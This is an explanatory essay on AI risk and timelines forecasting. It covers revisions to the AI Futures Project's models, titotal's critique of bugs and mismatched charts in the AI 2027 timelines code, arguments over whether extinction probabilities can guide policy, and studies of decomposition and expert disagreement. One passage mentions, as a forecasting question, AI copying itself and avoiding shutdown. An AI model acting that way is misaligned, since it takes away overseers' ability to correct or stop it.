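Today's uplift matters most, and the evidence on it is poor. The 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this range was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 is an average from a survey of Anthropic staff, who may well overestimate. The doubling time also relies on Anthropic surveys, in which reported uplift was 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so part of the apparent growth could come from comparing different groups and different averages.

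A commenter raised the more basic doubt that a company that fires all its programmers gets nothing, however much AI had sped them up, unless the AI can work without them. The full model partly deals with this by tracking the share of coding tasks that AI can do alone and calculating the uplift of an Automated Coder from that share. The three-input version assumes that speeding up programmers and being able to work without them go together.

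The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the level the authors guessed a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold growth each year, but the authors expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. A slight increase seems fair, but a larger one doesn't, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The AI Futures Project also noted that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift inputs. The three methods share the rest of the simulator too, so a mistake there would affect them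 all.

The forecast dates became only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident with his inputs, so he lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Takeoff became somewhat slower because the simulator now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms.

The authors also clarified that their dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. Some of them had already been assuming this, while the model's documentation implied the opposite. Anyone who uses the dates in a risk estimate therefore has to account separately for the chance of a slowdown. In the three-date example, a 20% chance that governments stop development until after 2050 would multiply each arrival probability by 0.8 and lower the total from 17%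 to 13.6%.

### November 2026: a much earlier date

The forecasts moved again within three months. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

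They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. The estimate behind the change is imprecise and concerns a single company. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought people who had followed what Anthropic and OpenAI reported about their own pace should have moved their dates months earlier. He also warned that past measurements are noisy, and that when progress is exponential, a small difference in its acceleration can greatly change the arrival date.

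## What outsiders found in the AI 2027 timelines code

The AI Futures Project's simulator replaced an earlier model, which the group published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the story's website within weeks. In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The model's authors later replied to nearly every point, which makes this the best-documented outside check of a published AI forecasting model. They corrected one calculation and conceded that several descriptions were wrong or unclear, but they still dispute the central criticism.

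### What the April 2025 model computed

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. This is a system that does any coding task 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. They used two methods. The first, time-horizon extension, has five steps:

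1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes, the length of task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do with 80% reliability.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, both in working time (2,000 hours to the year).
3. Work out how long the growth takes if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that they all take the same time, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more.
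4. Add about four months for the system to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better systems than the ones they release.
5. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.

The 15 minutes and the 10% were fixed numbers, but most of the other inputs were distributions, which the program sampled thousands of times. Lifland's median result was August 2027.

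The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. It then adds months for each difficulty the test leaves out, such as handling a huge codebase or working without feedback. Lifland trusted this method more, and it gave him a median of December 2028. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch entered their own inputs and got 2032. Lifland then used his judgement to adjust for everything the models left out and settled on 2030, but he published no calculation for this adjustment.

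The authors also published the simulation code, which was only about 300 lines long, and their reasons for each input. They offered to pay people who found mistakes.

### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

titotal's main target was the shrinking doublings in step 3. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings there could ever be take only ten times as long as the first. With the model's setting of 4.5 months, that is 45 months. Counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029, whatever it was at the start and whatever a superhuman coder needs. For later dates, the formula returns complex numbers. The table works out step 3 alone, before AI speeds anything up.

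| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Months if all doublings are equal | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 month | 9.3 | 42 | 28 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 minutes | 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

The first three rows cover Lifland's 80% confidence range. Going from the bottom of that range to the top adds more than five years if every doubling takes the same time, and 13 months if each takes less time than the last.

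The last row comes from a Reddit user, who ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. In the table, the 36 extra doublings add only eight months if each doubling takes less time than the one before. When the user ran the full model, the median moved to 2035 because the simulations with equal doublings took so much longer, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the dispute in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025), agreed that this result was absurd. He added that the authors had built the model for one starting point and that it would need changes to work from another.

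Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a similar answer in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They think how hard a doubling is depends on what AI can already do, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. With a 15-nanosecond starting horizon, the first doubling would then take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after 163 years instead of 45 months.

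This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but the program did not make the adjustment, so a reader who changed one input without knowing about the other got nonsense. The answer also doesn't apply to the first three rows, where only the target changes. The small differences there follow directly from the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter, so they are only as believable as the reasons for that assumption.

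In April those reasons were weak. The write-up cited a recent speed-up in METR's data, based on few points, and an intuition that people find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this intuition applies to language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects. A footnote mentioned that superhuman AI might have an infinite horizon, but questioned whether it would.

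In another footnote, the authors argued that companies now release their systems sooner after training. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion. If GPT-4 was released seven months after training and Grok 3 after one, a chart that uses release dates makes recent progress look faster than it was. The authors withdrew the argument.

They did not withdraw the curve, and by December they thought 45% had been too low. They now rely mainly on the infinite-horizon argument, as they do for the successor model. That argument is a good reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth at some point, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun, or that each doubling takes 10% less time rather than 3%.

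Lifland tested the 10% by estimating how much easier long doublings are than short ones, without first working out what his answers implied. His comparison of tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30% less. By his own judgement, the formula accelerates too much at first and too little later. He looked for a better formula that was about as simple, didn't find one, and used 8% in the new model. He called the test weak evidence because it only compares one of his intuitions with another.

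METR's data can't settle the matter either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six possible futures, each with a plausible reason to trust some data points over others, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The AI 2027 authors wrote that they liked this part and that it would have fit on their own blog. But if so many curves are defensible, the forecast depends heavily on which one its author finds natural.

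### A bug in the AI speed-up

The calculation that the authors corrected was step 5. Lifland thought that AI already made research on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025, and that superhuman coders would make it 8.5 times as fast. The program had to fill in the values between. It raised the multiplier by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, so halfway to the superhuman coder the value was

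√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

titotal ran this formula backwards and got about 0.6 for 2022. Taken literally, a value below 1 means that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made progress on algorithms 3 to 30% faster.

titotal concluded that the equation was unjustified. It turned out that Lifland had meant to use a different one, which applies the constant percentage only to the part of the multiplier above 1. That part goes from 0.1 to 7.5, so the halfway value should have been

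1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

When this version runs backwards, the multiplier approaches 1 but never drops below it. The model attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power. So with the bug, overall progress at the halfway point was about 2.03 times its 2024 rate instead of 1.43 times. Fixing this one formula moves Lifland's median nine months later.

titotal exposed the bug by running the model over years for which people already had a rough idea of the answer. Readers of the write-up couldn't have found it, because the description was too loose to show which formula Lifland intended. The faulty line of code also looks reasonable.

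The fix also changed how well the model matches METR's record. titotal had found that the shrinking-doublings curve fitted the past badly once it included the speed-up, and that the equal-doublings curve fitted only loosely. After the fix, the shrinking-doublings curve fits well, while the equal-doublings curve fits the earliest systems worse. The authors admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. They also put little weight on the earliest points, which come from a different set of tests, and this is equally a reason for caution about the good fit.

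### Where the write-up and charts didn't match the code

For the second method, the write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put the target score in 2026. titotal found that the simulation code didn't include this calculation. The code instead used date ranges that the forecasters had typed in. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

titotal at first also accused the authors of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, and retracted this when they showed him the table. The authors said that they had used the curve as one consideration among several, and they added a sentence to make that clear.

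A sentence about the curve's upper limit was also misleading. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders AI 2027*, a copy of the write-up on the Alignment Forum, still has the original claim that changing the limit "doesn't change the forecast much". The authors had guessed a limit of 2.0 and tried changing it by 0.25, so every limit they tried was above the target score of 1.5. titotal pointed out that with a limit of 1.4, the curve never reaches the target. The website's version now includes the words "within this range". The authors still defend their guess, which drew on METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores. But they basically agreed that the RE-Bench part served no purpose, blamed time pressure, and left it out of the new model.

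A different outsider argued in *Comments on AI 2027* against counting gaps at all, because forecasters are poor at guessing which abilities a job requires and discover more gaps after AI has closed the ones they listed. One reply was that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously remote from real work. The model included an allowance for unlisted gaps, but the forecasters disagreed about its size. Lifland's median was 5.5 months and FutureSearch's was 14.7 months.

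The best-known chart on the AI 2027 website had several faults. It showed the time horizon rising along a smooth curve that didn't come from the model. The caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%. The chart also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest systems in METR's data. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, but other members of the team had posted new AI results on the chart as evidence that AI 2027 was on track.

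Months later, the authors discovered that the chart had its own bug, so the curve didn't show the 15% in the caption. They apologised and added real runs of the model to the chart. In their defence, they said the curve rose faster during 2025 than a typical run did. The same results might therefore have looked even better against the real model, but readers had no way to know that.

The authors also agreed that "exponential" was a confusing label for the case with equal doublings. Once step 5 adds the help from AI, growth in that case accelerates too.

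### How far the forecast moved

Lifland had revised the model before the critique came out. The revision is dated 7 May and was posted on the website in June without an announcement, for which he apologised. He credited another outsider, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring all of the changes. The table shows how each change moved Lifland's median, in months.

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
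|---|---|---|
| Research effort has diminishing returns | +13 | +8 |
| Shrinking doublings become more likely as the horizon grows | +5 | −1 |
| Software's share of progress is uncertain | +3 | +2 |
| The rate at which doublings shrink is uncertain | +1 | +1 |
| Software's starting share rises from 50 to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of staff growth | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of computing power | 0 | +2 |
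| **All changes together** | **+18** | **+15** |

The rows don't add up to the totals, partly because each comes from a separate set of 5,000 random runs. The first method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the second's from December 2028 to March 2030.

The speed-up bug was still in the revised code. Fixing it moved the first method's median again, to November 2029. Johnson's suggestions therefore account for about 18 months of the delay and titotal's critique for nine, although titotal got nearly all the public attention. With Lifland's inputs, the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

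The authors consider this a substantial change but think their main claim still holds, since 30% is still a serious possibility. In their first reply, in June, they said that titotal's points would not move their median significantly, but they later edited that sentence. titotal thought most of his objections still applied to the May version. He particularly disliked its new treatment of the curve, in which doublings start to get shorter in about 90% of runs, sometimes after a delay he thought nobody had justified.

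### A flawed model or none

titotal's conclusion went beyond the code. He had seen people make life decisions because of AI 2027, and he thought a model should have a strong theoretical basis or a good record against data before anyone did that. He offered no forecast of his own and advised people to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The authors replied that people can't avoid the question, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is weighing a high cost now for a career that may last 40 years. If she ignores AI because it is speculative, she in effect assumes it will arrive late.

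A writer on AI governance accepted titotal's technical points but sided with the authors here, arguing that doing nothing is also a bet, and one that most people make about AI. In policy work, there may be no plan that suits every timeline. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years should perhaps join a state government now, while someone who expects it in 30 years would do better to build up expertise first.

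But a bad model can be worse than none if people trust it more than the guess it replaced. One commenter gave the example of *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper from 2010 that politicians cited to justify austerity in Europe. Critics later found that a spreadsheet formula had averaged 15 countries instead of 20. As a compromise, another commenter suggested consulting a wide range of models, including ones in which progress stalls, and giving this one little weight.

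The two sides are partly making different comparisons, and a model can help the people who built it while misleading its readers. The authors compare the model with their own unaided judgement, and it seems to have been useful to them. Lifland says Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in significant part because of it. titotal was thinking of readers who would never open the code and might take the output for a measurement.

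In a comment on the *Response*, an AI safety researcher gave a greater than 50% chance that superintelligence requires at least one more breakthrough. Nobody knows how long a breakthrough takes, so adding that step would spread the forecast over many more years. The model has no input for such a breakthrough, so the objection applies to the authors' use of the model as well as to readers'.

### Whether the charts lent the story authority

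titotal suspected that AI 2027 spread so widely because it combined a gripping story with what looked like rigorous research. The authors answered that the story had gone viral and the timelines model had not. The website's front page called the scenario a best guess and compared it to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan. But the timelines write-up had no prominent warning that it relied heavily on judgement, and they added one in December. Lifland had hesitated because he feared that some readers would then dismiss the model entirely, and he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning.

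The way the team chose 2027 gives titotal some support, because the finished model was more of a check on the date than its source. One of the authors recalled that the team first set the story's date from his own median at the time, which rested on general arguments and a crude early version of the second method. They did most of the modelling later. An author explained in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post that by the time the team's medians had moved, it was too late to rewrite the story. They published it with a footnote saying that their medians were somewhat later.

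A reader on LessWrong complained that if forecasters choose both the curve and its inputs by feel, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the inputs to fit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He also said the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

Mowshowitz praised the substance of the critique but objected to its tone, especially the word "bad" in the title. He agreed that the model should have included more uncertainty, but pointed out that this makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones. He thought titotal was holding the authors to the standards of physics, which no forecast of AI could meet, and that most other claims about the future of AI would fail the same scrutiny much sooner.

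Tyler Cowen, who had complained in 2023 that nobody had modelled AI risk, took the episode as proof that such work needs traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered that a stranger had just reviewed the model in public and the authors had fixed it. A commenter replied that a journal's reviewers would have done this before publication, and that far fewer people would read the critique than had read the story. The authors had sought comments before publication from hundreds of people, by their own count, but the published model still contained the bug.

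### What the check required

titotal needed the code to discover that the RE-Bench curve played no part in the simulation, and he needed the input values to run the formulas backwards. He also needed the authors' cooperation. They answered his questions for weeks, and Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors. For the speed-up bug, even all this wasn't quite enough. titotal could show that the formula gave strange results, but only Lifland knew that he had meant to write another one.

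titotal spent a lot of his spare time on the work, drawing about a dozen new graphs and writing an article almost as long as the write-up. The article covered only one of the five research supplements published with AI 2027. The authors later paid him and Johnson $500 each. He had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but he changed his mind because it kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. A model with a few hundred readers would probably not have attracted such a persistent critic.

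The critique appeared a little over two months after the model. The authors did not publish their full reply, in which they measured the bug's effect, until December. By the end of that month they had replaced the model.

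## Whether the estimates can be tested, and whether they should guide policy

titotal could check the AI 2027 model against past years, but nobody can do this with an estimate of existential catastrophe, because none has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should therefore not base decisions on such estimates.

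Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object when a government limits what people may do because of an estimate of extinction risk that it can't justify to them. For example, a ban on releasing open AI models would deprive people and companies of definite benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers or companies estimating the risk for their own purposes, and they are not against forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI specialists. When he and Kapoor reissued the essay in 2026, they added that it is usually good to put numbers on forecasts.

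### Past cases, theories and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to somebody who doubts it. The most common is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether somebody will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

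A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory, even for an event that nobody has seen. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency depends on size to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests helps them estimate how big an asteroid would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the closest attempts for AI far weaker. Those attempts, including Cotra's, start from the human brain and concern only when a powerful AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

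Carlsmith's six premises aren't a theory in this sense either, because their probabilities come from outside the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor add that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so a careful forecaster always ends with a guess, as Lifland did when he adjusted his model's date for the Automated Coder.

The remaining justification for relying on an estimate is the forecaster's good track record. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the specialists gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a record on other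 subjects can show which group to believe. For example, an excellent record of forecasting elections would be no reason to take a forecaster seriously if they announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

### How many questions a test would need

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records reveal little about whether someone overestimates rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing that the first is more accurate using the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

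Those numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions in this example, so one of them may simply get easier ones. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability *p* is below 1%. There, G's expected Brier score is worse by

(0.01 − *p*)²,

which averages about 0.00003. That is tiny, but luck on all the other questions now cancels out. The test then needs roughly 100,000 to 150,000 questions with either score. If the tester asks only about events with a true probability below 1%, it needs between 1,000 and 1,500. That would be a lot of work but not impossible. However, it would only show that F is good at rare events in general, such as earthquakes or bankruptcies. The lack of similar cases is therefore a much better objection than the arithmetic.

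Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because scoring rules reward an unsure forecaster for reporting the mean of her range, which can be far above the median. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 3.4%. But the mean is the right probability for a bet, as the argument over Froolow's simulation showed, so reporting it isn't a bias. Their point about who makes these forecasts is more convincing. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study it or forecast it, and few participants in the tournament changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

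### Splitting a question into parts

Modellers often defend decomposition by arguing that narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones. Researchers have tested this, mostly on quantities that anyone can look up. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 students into two groups. One group estimated totals directly, such as the number of packs of Polaroid colour film that Americans used in 1970. The other estimated the parts, including the population, the share of families with a camera and the packs used per camera. Estimating the parts gave a worse answer in one of 13 comparisons and a significantly better one in nine. For American tobacco production, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those calculated from parts.

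In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that the benefit of breaking an estimate into parts depends on the question. They gave ten problems to 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates. The table shows the typical error for six of the problems, where 1 means an exact answer and 10 means an answer ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Error when people estimated the whole | Error when people estimated the parts |
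|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting the question into parts made estimates more accurate for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but less accurate for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly twentyfold improvement on the large quantities, but they got this figure by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing the errors instead shows that splitting typically reduced the error by a factor of between four and five. On the small quantities, splitting roughly doubled the error.

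The probability of an AI catastrophe is very uncertain, which favours splitting it into parts. But MacGregor and Armstrong also require that people know the parts better than the whole, and that their errors on the parts don't all go in the same direction. The students knew the population of the United States much better than its tobacco crop, but none of Carlsmith's premises is a familiar fact like that. Froolow's survey also suggests that people tend to be optimistic or pessimistic about several premises at once. If someone sets all six premises 20% too high, the product is about three times too high (1.2⁶ = 2.99).

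Who breaks a problem into parts may also matter. In a small side test, Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students break up two problems themselves. These students did worse on both than 11 others who were given the parts, though the difference could have been due to chance.

Splitting an estimate into parts doesn't seem to give people a better sense of their own uncertainty. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* describes two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated how long their projects would take, both as a whole and task by task. Almost half of the actual times fell in the outermost 1% tails of the students' distributions, and splitting the work into tasks made no difference. A Monte Carlo simulation that used ranges like these would produce far too narrow a range of results.

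Forecasting experiments give some support for splitting an estimate into parts. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* reports that when several unusual events disturb a series of figures, forecasters do better if they estimate the effect of each event separately. But it also says that many proposed methods rest on "an act of faith" that splitting must help. None of these experiments tested estimates of the probability of something that had never happened.

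### Longer lists, higher totals

Listing more alternatives can raise an estimate, the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people estimated a 58% chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. When people instead judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. An estimate that adds up scenarios, like Wildeford's, may therefore grow as its author describes more of them.

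People also tend to overlook what a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several branches, people moved only a small part of those branches' probability to "all other problems", although all of it belonged there. Readers of a fault tree for AI may underestimate the probability of its missing branches in the same way.

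The overall chance of catastrophe calculated from a list of risks depends heavily on how those risks are assumed to be related. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 specialists assessed 24 kinds of AI risk in a survey published in June 2026. They judged that, if current trends continue, 18 of these risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event. The researchers warned readers not to combine the figures because the categories overlap.

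### Eight weeks of argument

Modellers also hope that finding the source of a disagreement will help people resolve it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find that source directly. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. All the worried participants were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, forecast and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

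The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they heard during the project weren't why they had changed their estimates.

The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the worried group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares's list of requirements has the same structure, so part of the disagreement may be about whether to list the conditions for survival or the conditions for catastrophe. People can't settle that by comparing probabilities for Carlsmith's premises.

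The groups almost agreed on the probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. When asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about timing.

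The participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were generally unpersuaded by theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. Another informative question was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds. Still, the institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair.

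The study can't show whether a model like Carlsmith's would have helped, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose people who disagreed strongly and didn't compare groups with and without a shared model. It does show that long discussion between well-informed people may hardly change their estimates. The institute has published the anonymised answers and its code, so readers can rerun the analysis, but they can't reproduce the judgements behind the answers.

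### Looking for questions with earlier answers

In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative questions. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters, asking which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their own estimate of extinction risk would change if it happened or didn't.

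An informative question is one whose answer is likely to change someone's estimate a lot. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 3% and gives an event a 15% chance (the numbers are invented). If the event would raise her estimate to 10%, her estimate must fall to about 1.8% if it doesn't happen, because the average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to be 3%. Learning whether the event happens would move her estimate by about 2.1 percentage points on average. For an event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 1-in-1,000 chance, the average change is about 0.1 points.

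Among the questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The most informative question in the published ranking, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the forecasting sites. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the specialists also valued questions about whether alignment had succeeded.

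These scores measure how people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they will. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check this as the questions are answered, starting in 2030. Even then, a group that had been right about AI in 2030 might be wrong about extinction by 2100. The questions could still be useful in a runnable model. If the model's author links a question to the premise it affects and says in advance how the answer should change that premise, readers can check whether the author makes that change.

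### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), a web dashboard of forecasts by language models. Every week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

AIRO produced the Forecasting Research Institute's 6% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050. The institute reports that the four models' answers at launch ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). A few months earlier, the specialists on the LEAP panel had given a median answer of 2% to a similar question.

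AIRO shows readers the forecasts and how they change from week to week, but it has no shared causal model connecting the reasons to the numbers. Readers therefore can't change one reason and see a new result, or find out which step accounts for the fivefold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 10 September, the dashboard put the risk by 2050 at 6%. Harford wrote in his column of 23 September that it put the risk at less than 5%. The estimate may have fallen in between, but the reason is hard to determine without a list of inputs.

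Future AI capability is the closest thing AIRO has to an adjustable input. Each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, and forecasts the risk if the score turns out higher or lower. The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when the models assumed faster progress, meaning a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast.

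LEAP asks people similar questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median specialist gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 5% if it progresses rapidly. These answers can help someone combine a timelines model with a risk estimate. But they don't show how much a government would reduce the risk by slowing AI down, because worlds with slow progress may differ in other ways, such as having more cautious companies.

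Language models may be worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The best now match superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the models the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional forecasts. Researchers there also said that telling a language model to assume powerful AI will arrive soon doesn't work well, because the model raises its estimates for every AI question without working out the consequences. A runnable model calculates those consequences, at least within its own structure, and a reader can check each step.

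The institute is trying to measure how well AI systems judge cause and effect by having them forecast games of Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times, which nobody can do with the real world. The results may show how much less accurate forecasters are on causal questions than on ordinary ones, but they can't show whether the institute's 6% estimate is right.

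### Forecasts that have come due

People can already check some forecasts about AI progress, and the superforecasters have done badly on these. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up found that they had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that then occurred. Astral Codex Ten also counts as a failure a forecast from the summer of 2026, in which top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year.

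This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should trust the superforecasters over the AI specialists. Superforecasters usually start with how often something happened in the past and adjust a little, which may work badly for a technology that improves so quickly. Some experts reply that AI abilities rise together, so the many wrong forecasts may reflect a single mistake. Either way, people who underestimated AI's progress could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

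In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in the story *AI 2027*. It found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, events that take two years in the story would take about three.

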